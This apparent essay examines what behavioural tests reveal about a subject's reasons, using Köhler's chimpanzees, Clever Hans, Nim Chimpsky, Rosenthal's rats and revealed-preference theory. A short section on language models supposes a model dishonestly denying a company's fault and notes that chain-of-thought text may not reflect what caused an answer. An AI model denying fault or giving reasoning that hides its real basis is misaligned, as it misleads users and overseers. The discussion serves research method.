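# What behavioural tests show about a subject's own reasons, in animals and AI systems

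## Experiments, subjects and reasons

A behavioural test puts a subject in an arranged situation and records what it does. Psychologists have run such tests on animals for more than a century, and developers and outside researchers now test AI systems in much the same way. The test records only behaviour, such as a rat pressing a lever or a program refusing a request. People usually also want to know what the subject can do or what it likes, and often why it acted as it did. The subject's reasons are the hardest of these to infer from behaviour, as one of the most famous animal experiments shows.

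### Sultan and the boxes

Sultan was a young male chimpanzee at the Prussian Academy of Science's research station on Tenerife. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler tested him and eight other chimpanzees there, mostly in the first half of 1914. His book came out in German in 1917 and in English as *The Mentality of Apes* (Köhler, 1925). In every test, Köhler put food in plain sight, blocked the direct way to it and left a detour open, with everything the ape needed in view.

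On 24 January 1914, Wolfgang Köhler shut six of his chimpanzees in a smooth-walled room. A banana hung from the ceiling, out of reach, and a wooden box stood about two and a half metres away from it. All six jumped for the fruit. Sultan soon gave up, paced about, stopped in front of the box, tipped it towards the banana, climbed on and leapt. He did this five minutes after the fruit was hung and within a few seconds of stopping at the box. The next day, the box was five metres from the fruit, and Sultan dragged it almost directly underneath.

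Sultan found stacking boxes harder. When one box was too low, he picked up a second, waved it near the first and then flew into a rage. On 8 February he climbed on one box, looked up, got down and galloped round the room pulling the other behind him, which Köhler thought was to vent his temper. Then he stopped, pulled the box over and stood it on top of the first. Köhler still had to put the boxes together for him four times before he stacked them without hesitating. In April, after eating nothing all morning, he stacked three.

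That same month Köhler put three heavy stones in the box. Sultan tugged at it, took out one stone, tugged again, took out a second, and dragged the box to the fruit with the third still inside. Köhler thought this restraint was significant. Sultan unloaded the box only after pulling had failed, and mostly no further than he had to, so he was not just emptying it out of habit.

Köhler was arguing against the view that apes solve problems by chance. On that view, an ape faced with a problem makes all sorts of movements, a few of them happen to bring in the food, and the pleasure of success makes the lucky sequence more likely next time. Köhler answered by describing how the apes reached their solutions. After a pause, in which the ape often looked the scene over, it carried out the whole solution in one smooth run that fitted the layout from the first movement. He made this his criterion of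 insight. He also admitted that the same animals muddled about when they had to balance one box on another, and that success there was largely luck. The admission helps his case because it shows that he could tell fumbling from insight in the same ape.

Köhler concluded that chimpanzees show intelligent behaviour of the general kind familiar in human beings. He cautioned that the experiments hardly tested whether chimpanzees are occupied by things "merely thought about", because everything the ape needed was in sight. He also remarked that every intelligence test is also a test of the experimenter.

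In a preliminary trial, the chimpanzee Sultan got at a hanging basket of fruit by pulling its cord until the cord broke, and Köhler could not tell whether Sultan had meant to break it. Köhler decided to start again with simpler problems, in which the animal's behaviour could, if possible, be interpreted in only one way.

### Costello's Sultan

Eighty years later, the novelist J. M. Coetzee offered another interpretation of Köhler's experiments. *The Lives of Animals* (1997), which he delivered as two lectures at Princeton, is a story about Elizabeth Costello, an ageing Australian writer who gives a lecture and retells the experiments from Sultan's point of view.

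In her telling, Sultan is alone and hungry. The man who used to feed him has stopped. Instead the man hangs bananas from a wire three metres up, drags three crates into the pen and moves away, staying close enough for Sultan to smell him. Sultan realises that he is meant to think. The only right thought is how to use the crates to reach the bananas. It is wrong to wonder why the man is starving him, what he did to lose the man's affection, or why the man no longer wants his crates. Sultan builds a tower, eats, and wonders whether the punishment will end now. The next day there are stones in the crates, and he is not supposed to ask why.

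Coetzee's Costello complains that the procedure drives Sultan away from the more interesting question of why men behave like this, and towards the question of how to use one thing to get another. She says that deep down Sultan does not care about the banana problem and wants to know where home is and how to get there.

An obvious objection is that she made all of this up. Köhler reports no such thoughts, and her version is historically unfair to him. Sultan was with five other apes when he first encountered a box. The test with three boxes came months later, after one missed morning meal. Köhler also says that the animals might have learned to build without his help if he had let them get very hungry, which implies that he generally did not.

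Costello's defence is a poor one. She says there is no limit to how far we can think our way into another being. She once wrote a successful novel about Marion Bloom, a James Joyce character, and argues that if she can imagine her way into someone who never existed, she can do it for a bat or a chimpanzee. But there was no real Marion Bloom to prove her wrong, whereas Sultan did exist, and a guess about what was on his mind is true or false however well it reads.

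A better reply is to offer Costello's version as a hypothesis, without claiming to know that it is true. On this hypothesis, Sultan solved the box problem while taking the situation to be mainly about a change in how a particular man was treating him. Köhler's arrangement gave him no way to rule this out. He had collected evidence against chance, but Costello's Sultan doesn't act by chance. He pauses, surveys the pen and builds, as the real one did. Sultan can use a box on both accounts, which differ over what he took himself to be doing, and he would build the same tower in either case.

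Köhler would probably have rejected the idea. He believed that a chimpanzee lives within narrow limits of past and future, which leaves little room for brooding. He based this opinion on long acquaintance with chimpanzees, and said himself that he had barely tested it. One of his few tests gives mild evidence against it. He buried a pear in the sand outside the bars while Sultan watched. Sultan began playing and seemed to lose interest, but about a quarter of an hour later he was plainly trying to drag Köhler towards a stick that lay out of Sultan's reach. So he could remember an unseen pear for that long, though remembering the whole story of his capture and imprisonment would require much more.

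The book's evidence about how Sultan related to people is also mixed. The chimpanzees took little notice of a passive observer, which fits badly with the idea of an ape preoccupied by the man's motives. But when Sultan could not get a ladder to stand up under the fruit, he seized Köhler's hand and tried to pull him over to it. Köhler supposed that Sultan wanted to be handed the banana and shook him off. Sultan then caught the keeper, got him under the fruit and climbed on his shoulders. After that he insisted on this method, and Köhler trained him out of it for the sake of the experiments, through several violent scenes.

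Köhler and Sultan were at cross purposes here. The *intended question* of a test is what the experimenter designed it to find out. Köhler wanted to know whether a chimpanzee would see that a box or a ladder could serve as a step. The *subject's reading of the task* is what the subject takes the situation to be and to require, so far as it takes it to be anything. If Sultan had a reading that day, it allowed for the use of people. The last clause of the definition is there because some subjects may respond to a situation without taking it to be anything.

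In its modest form, Costello's hypothesis is that Sultan noticed a change in the man's conduct and that this influenced Sultan's behaviour. This is possible and could be tested. Nothing Köhler observed supports the grander form, that Sultan was pondering the justice of the universe.

### From behaviour to ability, preference and reason

Much confusion about tests like these comes from running together inferences that need different evidence.

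Success is often decent evidence of ability. Sultan moved the box under the banana unaided and got the fruit, so he could do it. But success can mislead, as it did with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended movements. Failure is weaker evidence of inability, because a subject can fail from lack of interest. In one test, Köhler stood a heavy cage against the bars, blocking access to some bananas outside. Sultan pushed it far enough aside to reach the fruit, then walked off. A little later, with the other young apes in the room, he cleared the cage away and raked the bananas in with a stick. Köhler concluded that Sultan had probably not been hungry the first time.

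A preference is a ranking of one option above another. One choice can hint at a ranking but rarely settles it. Koko, a chimpanzee of about three, once hesitated for some time over a box, giving it small pushes while he looked at the fruit on the wall. Köhler added a piece of orange to the bait, and within seconds Koko dragged the box at least three metres and got the fruit. Koko may have liked orange more than banana, but he may also have been responding to the larger amount of food, or to Köhler walking up and drawing attention to it. To learn which fruit Koko preferred, Köhler would have had to offer him both and let him choose, more than once. He didn't need to, because he only wanted to keep Koko trying.

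A *motivating reason* is the consideration for which a subject acts, as distinct from any other cause of its behaviour. Showing that a subject has an ability or a preference does not yet establish its motivating reason. The room for the early stacking tests was unbearably hot, and Köhler suspected that fatigue caused some of the blunders he saw there. If he was right, the heat helped to cause Sultan's mistakes but was not Sultan's reason for making them. A motivating reason has to involve what the subject wants and how it sees its situation. It therefore depends on *inner states*, such as beliefs, desires and feelings, which an observer has to infer from behaviour or from measurements inside the subject.

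### Having a reason and acting for it

Even an observer who knew everything a subject wanted and believed could not tell from that alone why it acted. The philosopher Donald Davidson made this point in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which Jeff Speaks explains step by step in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (2004).

Davidson holds that a reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, a man comes home and flips a switch because he wants light and believes that the switch will give it. He also alerts a burglar without knowing it. His desire and belief explain why he turned on the light intentionally but alerted the burglar unintentionally.

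A subject can have a desire and a belief that together give it a reason to do something, and can do that thing, without doing it for that reason. Suppose a man wants to cut his heating bill and knows that wearing a thick jumper would let him turn the thermostat down. This morning he puts on a thick jumper because his sister knitted it and she is coming to lunch, not to save money. A camera in the hallway would record the same behaviour whichever reason he acted on.

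Davidson says the missing element is the "because". He argues that the best account of it is causal, meaning that the reason for which someone acts is the one that brings the action about. When he wrote, many philosophers held that reasons could not be causes of anything, and according to *Reasons, actions, and the will* he did more than anyone to overturn that consensus. The causal view still has critics. In *Reasons for Action*, Hieronymi (2011) holds that Davidson's answer has caused confusion about reasons, and offers a different account of how an agent's own reasons explain what the agent does. People on either side of this dispute can accept the story of the jumper.

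Davidson recognised that being caused by a desire and a belief is not enough to make a movement an action done for a reason. He later described a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. The climber knows that letting go would achieve this, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the loosening, but he does not let go intentionally. The cause has to work "in the right way", and, as Speaks notes, it is difficult to spell out what that way is. Even a test that perfectly traced a movement back to a want and a belief would therefore leave open whether the subject acted for that reason.

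Davidson was writing about people, and whether animals can act for reasons at all is disputed. If Sultan could, the jumper problem applies to him. He wanted the bananas, and he could see that the box would help. Costello suggests he also hoped that obedience would end the punishment. Köhler's notes suggest a less literary possibility. One stacking session in the hot room lasted over an hour, and when Sultan finally got the fruit, Köhler let him go. An ape in that position might build to get the banana, to get out, or both. Building to get out is only a possibility, since at other times Köhler responded to a success by hanging up another banana. But Köhler was not looking for this motive, and he could not have detected it from a tower of boxes.

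### Language models as subjects

The AI systems that people most often test for reasons are language models. Developers train a language model to continue text, and usually train it further to act as an assistant. The model takes in text, calculates how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The text it starts from is the *prompt*, which may contain a question, standing instructions, a long document or a description of an imaginary office. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer or act.

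People test AI systems by their outputs partly because the outputs matter to users, who receive an answer, a piece of code or an email the model has sent. Outside testers also often have access only to the text that goes in and comes out. Even the developer, who has access to the whole system, has billions of numbers among which nobody can simply look up a belief or a reason. There are methods for measuring what happens inside a model, but interpreting the results takes inference too.

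When testing a model by its output, a tester can also give it the same prompt a thousand times, each time from the same starting state, or change a single word and run it again. Köhler lacked this advantage because Sultan could encounter a box for the first time only once.

The subject may still interpret the question differently from how the tester intended it. Suppose a tester gives a model a customer's complaint and asks for a reply, to see whether the model will honestly admit that the company was at fault. The model writes a denial. It may be dishonest, or it may have treated the request as a drafting job in the voice of a company that admits nothing. It may also have had no particular interpretation of the request and produced the sort of reply that usually follows such complaints. Its chain of thought might mention the company's voice, which would deserve the tester's attention. But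 the chain of thought is more text from the same system, and it can include a consideration that didn't produce the denial.

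## Problem-solving tests whose results had another explanation

Psychologists have caught both misleading successes, like that of Clever Hans, and misleading failures, usually by running the test again with one feature changed.

### Clever Hans

The horse Clever Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin who had spent years teaching him. By 1904 Hans seemed able to add, read, name the day of the week for a given date and recognise musical notes. He gave most of his answers by tapping his right forefoot. He also answered several other people, even when von Osten was away, so trickery looked unlikely. The psychologist Carl Stumpf investigated, and his student Oskar Pfungst did most of the experiments.

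In the tests described in *Clever Hans*, Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. He showed Hans cards with numbers on them that no person present could see. Hans tapped the right number in 8 per cent of 49 trials, compared with 98 per cent of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number. When von Osten asked, Hans tapped 14 times for an 8 that no person had seen, and 8 times for the same card once von Osten knew the number. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 sums right. When the two men repeated each sum knowing the answer, he got 29 out of 31 right.

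Hans was therefore getting the answers from a person. He did just as well when Pfungst did not ask the question, even silently, which counted against von Osten's belief that the horse could hear him forming it in his head. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. The questioner stood where Hans could hear him but not see him, asked for a number, then stepped into view and asked again. In the 35 trials in which Hans certainly could not see the questioner, he was right twice (6 per cent). In the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, he was right 89 per cent of the time. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort cannot explain the failures.

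In another 11 trials, Hans strained so hard to look round that Pfungst could not tell what he had seen. Earlier tests with smaller blinders had produced far more such doubtful cases, 39 out of 108, and Hans got 72 per cent of them right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see. By that count, Hans answered more than half of the "unseen" questions correctly, which would suggest that he did not need his eyes.

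Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking for a number, a questioner bent his head and trunk slightly forward to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans swung his foot back to where it started. The questioners did not know they were making these movements. Pfungst was also unaware of his own at first, although Hans was already answering him. When he later observed himself, he noticed a tension in his head and neck that grew as the count neared the number, then suddenly released and produced the jerk.

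Pfungst then gave the signals on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the 20th tap, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4 and did not move until the 14th tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such trials came out the same way. If Pfungst stooped to write a note, Hans started tapping although nobody had asked him anything. These trials are better evidence than Pfungst's attempt to time the movements with stopwatches. In the first timings of von Osten, the observers often recorded the horse as moving before the man. Their readings improved with practice, but von Osten refused to take part in another series.

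Later retellings often get these details wrong. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* gives 6 per cent as Hans's score when von Osten did not know the answer, but that figure comes from the trials in which Hans wore blinders. The article also says that Hans responded to changes of expression. Pfungst thought that raised eyebrows or flared nostrils might work as signals, but he could not rule out that the head moved with them. Hans also did not need to see a face, because he could take the signal to stop from a man who had turned his back.

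Pfungst concluded that Hans was unable to count, but his experiments support the narrower claim that Hans was not counting in these tests. Hans could get by on watching the questioner's head, so he had no need to count, whether or not he could have learned to. His behaviour also suggests how he understood the task. As far as Pfungst could tell, Hans never looked at the things he was supposed to count or the words he was supposed to read, and he always tried hard to see the questioner. When a questioner asked him which way was up and stood perfectly still, Hans moved his head about at random. Pfungst inferred that Hans had "noted that a head movement of some kind was expected of him" without knowing which.

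### Cats that greeted the experimenters

Hans needed a signal from the questioner. In a famous study of cats, it was enough for the experimenters to be in the room.

In *Cats in a Puzzle Box* (1946), the American psychologists Edwin Guthrie and George Horton described putting cats in a glass-fronted box with an upright pole inside. Any push that tilted the pole opened the door and set off a camera. Over some 800 escapes, a cat would often push the pole in almost exactly the same way as before, for instance by rubbing its flank along it. Guthrie held that an animal learns in a single trial to repeat whatever it was doing when the situation changed. The door's opening was such a change, so the photographs seemed to show cats repeating the movement they had happened to make just before it.

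In 1979 Bruce Moore and Susan Stuttard suggested in *Science* that the cats had instead been greeting the experimenters. Cats greet other cats and people by rubbing against them with the head and flank, and a cat that cannot reach the person will rub against something nearby. Guthrie and Horton had watched from where the cats could see them. Moore and Stuttard put cats in a similar box with a rod that did not open anything. The cats rubbed the rod in the same stereotyped way when a person was in sight, but not when nobody was.

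The photographs are therefore poor evidence for Guthrie's theory, since cats make this movement even when no escape reinforces it. His cats may still have learned something, such as that the pole mattered, because a cat can learn how a door works while greeting someone.

### Nim and his teachers

Nim Chimpsky was a chimpanzee who lived with people from the age of two weeks and learned signs from American Sign Language. His name is a pun on Noam Chomsky's, the linguist who held that only humans have language. Several research teams had already reported that apes could combine signs much as young children combine words. The psychologist Herbert Terrace wanted to know whether an ape's combinations were sentences that followed a grammar.

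The order of signs in the chimpanzee Nim's combinations at first looked like evidence that he was making sentences. Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979), in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, analysed more than 19,000 combinations that his teachers had recorded over about a year and a half. Nim put "more" before another sign 974 times and after it 124 times. When he combined a verb such as "tickle" with "me" or "Nim", he put the verb first 788 times and second 158 times. He might have had a habit of putting certain signs first and others last, whatever he combined them with. Terrace and colleagues checked this by predicting the frequency of each combination from how often its parts appeared in each position. The predictions had almost no correlation with what Nim did (0.0036, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), so simple position habits did not explain the order.

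Other features of Nim's signing looked less like a child's speech. Children's utterances get longer as they grow, but the average length of Nim's barely changed over 19 months. His longer utterances were mostly repetition, and his most common four-sign combination was "eat drink eat drink".

Terrace and colleagues then reviewed three and a half hours of videotape from nine sessions, studying both Nim and his teachers, and compared him with children at a similar stage. Of Nim's utterances that directly followed a teacher's, 39 per cent only repeated some or all of the teacher's signs. For the children, the figure was 18 per cent of all utterances. Children expanded on what the adult had just said in 21 per cent of their utterances, and Nim did so in 7 per cent of his. Nim also often interrupted. He signed at the same time as his teacher in 425 of 585 utterances (73 per cent, although the paper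 gives 71), and in most of these he had started while the teacher was still signing.

Nobody had noticed this, including observers fluent in sign language. In Scientific American's *Project Nim*, Terrace recalls that he had kept his eyes on Nim's hands because he thought they were making history. He says the teachers were making the same signs about a quarter of a second earlier, so Nim's signing was mainly imitative. That claim is stronger than the 1979 figures support. By the 1979 paper's definitions, more than half of Nim's utterances that directly followed a teacher's contained none of the signs the teacher had just made. Nim was not copying in those cases, though the teacher could still have prompted him by asking a question or holding up a banana.

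Terrace and colleagues also studied films of other apes. In one, all 35 of the chimpanzee Washoe's sign combinations followed a similar utterance or a prompt from her teacher. Washoe signed her famous "baby in my drink", about a doll in a cup, after her teacher pointed at the doll and then at the cup. In another famous case, she signed "water bird" near a swan when someone asked her what she saw. She may have coined a name for the swan, or she may have named the water and then the bird, and a single anecdote isn't enough to tell which.

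The evidence from the films is weaker than the evidence about Nim, because Terrace and colleagues assumed that a few short films would show the apes at their best. A film-maker who wants clear shots of signing may well film a drill instead, in which the teacher prompts constantly.

Chris O'Sullivan and Carey Yeager tested Nim after he had left Terrace's project and found that he imitated and interrupted less in relaxed conversation than in drills. His failure to converse was therefore partly a result of the lessons. The study does not show that he had learned a grammar, and his vocabulary was never the main point in dispute. Allen and Beatrice Gardner, who trained Washoe, had tested her vocabulary by showing her pictures that the person reading her signs could not see, a precaution much like Pfungst's.

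Terrace also came to believe that Nim signed only to get rewards he could not get otherwise. The tapes are not enough to support this claim about Nim's motivating reason, because an ape could copy its teacher either to get a banana or to keep the teacher's attention. The episode has become a standard warning, and critics of AI research have applied it to tests for scheming.

### Rats labelled bright and dull

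An experimenter can also affect how well an animal learns. In *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat*, Rosenthal and Fode (1963) tested whether experimenters obtain the data they expect. They gave 12 psychology students five rats each, all of the same strain, to train in a maze. They told six students that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes ("bright") and the other six that theirs had been bred to be bad at them ("dull"). The "bright" rats learned better than the "dull" ones.

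A second study, by Rosenthal and Lawson, had a similar result with rats in Skinner boxes, where an animal presses a lever for food. *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (Rosenthal, 1963) reports that chance would produce differences like these about once in a hundred experiments for one study and twice in a hundred for the other. At the end of one study, the researchers told the students the truth about the rats. Students with "dull" rats admired how cleverly Rosenthal had fooled the others, but insisted that their own rat "was obviously really dull."

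The students' own accounts suggest that the labels on the cages affected the rats through handling. Students with "bright" rats said they had handled them more, and more gently. A rat that is used to friendly handling may well be calmer in a maze and learn it faster. If so, the difference in learning was real, and only the explanation by breeding was false. Rosenthal doubted that cheating explained the difference. The cheating he knew of mostly worked against the effect, because some students with "dull" rats prodded them along. Biased observation is harder to exclude. Rosenthal had the students' records checked and found few errors, although across his studies the more biased experimenters tended to make more of them, in the direction they expected. Checking the records may not reveal that a student misjudged what the rat did.

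Critics have disputed how general the effect is. Rosenthal claimed to have found it to some degree in all 12 of his studies that allowed a test, most of them with people. The usual task was to rate how successful the people in photographs looked, and experimenters who expected high ratings got higher ones. In 1968 Theodore Barber and Maurice Silver reviewed 31 experiments on the effect and judged that most had not clearly demonstrated it. Chow (1994), in *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, had three groups of experimenters repeat the photograph task and found no sign of the effect. That is evidence against the studies with people, but it has little bearing on the rats, because experimenters handle rats and don't handle people who are rating photographs. Either way, whoever trains and scores the animals should not know which group they belong to, since this precaution takes little effort.

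### Chimpanzees that begged and chimpanzees that competed

An animal's failure on a test can mislead researchers as badly as a success can, and the error is harder to catch because there is no surprising performance to explain. The best-known dispute of this kind is about whether chimpanzees understand that other individuals see things.

In 1996 Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy published a long series of experiments with seven young chimpanzees. The chimpanzees already knew how to beg by holding out a hand to a person. Povinelli and Eddy gave them a choice of two people, only one of whom could see them. For example, one person wore a blindfold over her eyes and the other wore one over her mouth, or one had a bucket over her head and the other held a bucket beside hers. The chimpanzees mostly begged without regard to which person could see them. They did well from the start only when one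 person faced them and the other had her back turned. With practice they improved in some other conditions, but this looked more like learning a rule about faces and postures than understanding sight. Young children passed a similar test.

Brian Hare, Josep Call, Bryan Agnetta and Michael Tomasello thought the set-up might be at fault. A chimpanzee seldom has another individual offering to hand over food, but it often has rivals who will take food if they see it. In experiments published in 2000, they put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room with two pieces of food in it. Both animals could see one piece, but only the subordinate could see the other, which lay behind a barrier. A subordinate that goes for food in front of a dominant usually loses it. The subordinates went more often for the piece that the dominant could not see.

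The subordinate chimpanzee might have been watching which way the dominant moved and going the other way. To control for this, the experimenters let the subordinate into the room slightly earlier in some trials, so it had to choose before the dominant could set off. The subordinate might also have preferred to eat next to a barrier. When Hare and colleagues used a transparent barrier, which gave the same cover but did not block the dominant's view, the subordinate no longer preferred the food beside it.

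In 2002 Povinelli and Rosalyn Karin-D'Arcy ran a similar competition and found no reliable preference for the hidden food. Juliane Bräuer, Call and Tomasello replied in 2007 that the distance between the pieces of food mattered. When the pieces were close together, a dominant could reach both, so it made little difference which one the subordinate tried for first. Their reply is a good one because they produced both results by changing the distance. The preference appeared again when they set the food further apart and disappeared when they moved it closer.

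The apes' failure in the earlier begging test may also have another explanation. In 2004 Juliane Kaminski, Call and Tomasello gave apes a single person to beg from and varied the direction of her body and her face separately. The apes took account of her face, but only when her body was turned towards them. They may have taken body direction as a sign of whether she was inclined to give them food at all. If the apes in the earlier test did the same, two people who both sat facing them would have seemed equally likely to give food, even if one wore a blindfold.

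Together, these studies show that the begging test is not a safe basis for concluding that chimpanzees know nothing about what others see. The competition test may show that they do know something about it, or only that they follow a rule about rivals and lines of sight. Changing the setting can't by itself settle which explanation is right.

### Children and the teddy bear

Children may not understand a task as intended, even when an experimenter explains it in words. In a test devised by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, an adult lays out two equal rows of counters and a child agrees that they have the same number. The adult then spreads out one row and asks again. Most children under about six say that the longer row has more. Piaget concluded that they do not yet grasp *conservation*, the fact that rearranging things leaves their number unchanged.

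James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson suspected that the children were answering a different question from the one the adult meant to ask. When an adult deliberately rearranges something and then repeats a question the child has already answered, the child may suppose that the rearrangement matters, or that the adult wants a new answer. In 1974 they tested 80 children between about four and six years old, using a "naughty" teddy bear that came out of his box and messed up the row, apparently by accident. Roughly 63 per cent of the children said that the number was still the same when the teddy bear made the change, compared with roughly 16 per cent when the adult made it.

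This seems to show that many young children understand conservation and that Piaget's test failed to detect it. But the teddy bear might also have raised scores by distracting the children. A child watching a naughty bear may not notice what happened to the counters, and may repeat the first answer because nothing seems to have changed. Chris Moore and Douglas Frye tested this in 1986 by having the bear sometimes add or remove a counter, so that "the same" became the wrong answer. The children then did worse with the bear than with the adult. Some of the correct answers in the original experiment were therefore probably not evidence that the children understood conservation. In 1990 Eames, Shorrocks and Tomlinson also failed to find that children scored higher with the teddy bear.

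McGarrigle and Donaldson's suspicion has some support from an experiment that did not rely on toys. In 1984 Judith Samuel and Peter Bryant questioned 252 children aged five to eight only after the rearrangement. The children made fewer mistakes than when the question was asked both before and after. Older children still did better than younger ones, so the repeated question explains some of the failures, but a real age difference remains.

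### What a maze means to a rat

The philosopher Vinciane Despret generalises from cases like these in *Thinking Like a Rat* (Despret, 2015). She argues that an experimental result becomes an artefact when the subject responds to a different question from the one the scientist thinks he is asking. To find out which question the subject answered, the scientist has to consider its point of view.

Despret's main example is the maze. Psychologists used mazes to measure learning in general, and treated the walls as neutral. Despret points out that rats habitually run along walls and touch them. She suggests that a rat remembers a route bodily, as a series of curves, textures and temperatures, and finds its way home by checking that the same sensations recur. If so, the rat uses walls as guides, and since a maze is almost entirely walls, a rat that runs it well may be doing what rats do in any building.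 Researchers can't find this out from the maze, because a rat in a corridor has no choice but to follow the wall.

Despret takes much of this from the naturalist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that every animal lives in a world made up of the things that have meaning for it. Uexküll complained, unfairly, that American maze researchers had never asked whether rats measure distance in paces. In 1908 Harvey Carr and John Watson trained rats in a maze and then shortened some of the alleys. The rats ran at full speed into the end walls, as if carrying out a learned sequence of movements. A year earlier, Watson had reported that a rat without eyes, whiskers or a sense of smell could still learn a maze. Despret describes this experiment with justified disgust, remarking that Watson had to starve the animal before it would run. But the finding fits her own idea of a route remembered in the muscles,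 though it came from an experimenter with no interest in the rat's point of view.

Despret's argument is stronger where it points to something an experimenter has overlooked and can change. She reports an observation from the French researcher Michel Meuret about trials of cattle feed. Cows eating a new dry fodder will stop when they see the group next to them getting fresh grass, apparently because they expect some too. An experimenter can then learn little about the fodder from how much they eat, but can test that explanation by putting up a screen. A similar case, not from Despret, involves rats. In 1966 two teams independently found that rats in a runway were responding to odours left by earlier rats. These odours, which experimenters had overlooked, indicated whether the last rat had found food. Once researchers knew this, they could change the floor or the order of the animals.

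Despret presents Meuret's own work with goats and sheep as an example of good method. His team follows one animal all day at close range and records every bite. The team looks for animals that ignore the observer and avoids leaders and would-be leaders, which leaves 15 to 20 per cent of the group as candidates. It doesn't sample at random, as is usual, because some goats react badly to having a personal observer. They start pushing others off their food, as if they had risen in rank, or their companions attack them. Meuret considers it a good sign when a goat shoves the observer aside to reach a plant.

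The team had a sensible reason to change its method, since the old one had a known source of error. But the new method may not give more accurate figures for what goats eat. Goats that are indifferent to people may also feed differently from other goats, and Despret does not compare the selected animals with the rest, so the size of any error introduced by the selection is unknown.

Despret's better formulation is that there is no artefact without generalisation. Hans's taps were excellent evidence that a horse can detect tiny movements of a man's head, and they misled people only because people took them as evidence about arithmetic. Despret overreaches when she writes that animals always respond to another question because they always expect something. If that were true of every experiment, it could not help anyone tell a good experiment from a bad one.

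So her approach can lead to better experiments, but only when the guess about the animal's point of view predicts that some change in the set-up will alter the behaviour. Her account of the cows makes such a prediction. Until someone adds one, much of her account of the maze remains just an attractive description of what a rat might be doing.

### What the successful controls had in common

The controls that worked began with a particular rival explanation. Pfungst asked whether the horse needed a questioner who knew the answer, and then whether it needed to see the questioner. For each question, he arranged trials in which a horse that could count would do well but one that was watching people would do badly. Moore and Stuttard's empty room and Hare's transparent barrier likewise each removed the one thing that mattered in the rival explanation and kept nearly everything else the same.

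Studying the people also helped explain the results. Hans took cues from von Osten's head and shoulders, and Nim from his teachers' hands. Witnesses had missed these cues because they were watching the animal. Terrace told Columbia Magazine that his team had focused so closely on the chimpanzee that they paid no attention to the teacher.

Pfungst went further than Terrace by producing the behaviour at will. He could make Hans give 14 as the sum of 3 and 4, which left little room for dispute about what caused the horse's answers. Terrace's tapes established that teachers usually signed first, but he could not repeat the sessions with the teachers' hands still, so critics could still dispute how much of Nim's signing depended on them.

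When subjects fail a test but pass a control version of it, the control also needs checking, because they may pass it for the wrong reason. Moore and Frye checked for this by having the teddy bear take a counter away, so that a child who had stopped paying attention would get the answer wrong.

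## Why the same behaviour fits different reasons

Pfungst could test whether Clever Hans was counting or watching people because the two would lead to different behaviour. Often, though, two or more incompatible explanations predict the same behaviour in every test anyone has run, and sometimes in every test anyone could run. Philosophers of science call this *underdetermination*. Economists face a simple case of it, because they have long tried to work out what people prefer from what they choose.

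### What a choice reveals

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on people's choices, without any claims about how much satisfaction goods give them. If a shopper takes the pears when she could have had the apples, she reveals a preference for pears. The method works only if her choices are consistent, so Samuelson added a condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, as Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) explain in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, a person who chooses x and rejects y from one set of options does not choose y from any other set that contains x. Economists have used such conditions to define rational choice and to predict what people will do.

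The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought it was confused to judge choices by their consistency with each other. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

In his best-known example, a fruit basket reaches a dinner guest with one apple left in it, and she takes nothing. If the basket had also held a second apple, she would have taken the first. Taken as revealed preferences, her choices imply that she prefers nothing to the apple in one case and the apple to nothing in the other, which violates the weak axiom. Yet her choices aren't odd, because she would like an apple both times but thinks it rude to take the last one. Someone who saw only the first basket would conclude that she did not want an apple.

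In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance. The acquaintance then mentions that there will also be cocaine, and the person decides to stay at home. Adding an option has again reversed the choice between two others, but for a different reason. The dinner guest follows a rule about what else is in the basket, while the person invited to tea cares about the company and treats the offer of cocaine as evidence about it. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had described a similar case in 1957. A customer in an unfamiliar restaurant orders fish rather than steak, then switches to steak when he hears that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs. He doesn't want either, but takes them as a sign that the cook can handle a steak.

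Economists can remove these reversals by describing the options more finely. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple when another is left" are different acts, and the guest likes only the second. Bhattacharyya and colleagues work out a general way to do this but argue that it does not refute Sen's point. To redescribe the options correctly, an observer must already know which differences between the two baskets mattered to the guest. Hudík writes in *When x Becomes x'* that choice theorists have no systematic account of when an option on one menu is the same as an option on another, and rely on intuition. If every change in circumstances makes a new option, nobody faces the same option twice, and no behaviour could violate the axiom.

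Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, offer a different solution. They list the options that a norm forbids on each menu, and require only that the person choose the best of what remains. For the guest, the only forbidden choice is taking the apple from the one-apple basket. This works well if somebody knows the norm independently of the behaviour. But their model allows any list that leaves at least one option open on each menu, so an observer who may invent norms can fit any behaviour by supposing that a norm forbade everything the person didn't take.

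Animals' choices raise the same difficulty. Hare and colleagues thought to try a transparent barrier in their competition test because they already suspected that whether a rival could see the food mattered to the chimpanzees.

### A hen that stands on wire mesh

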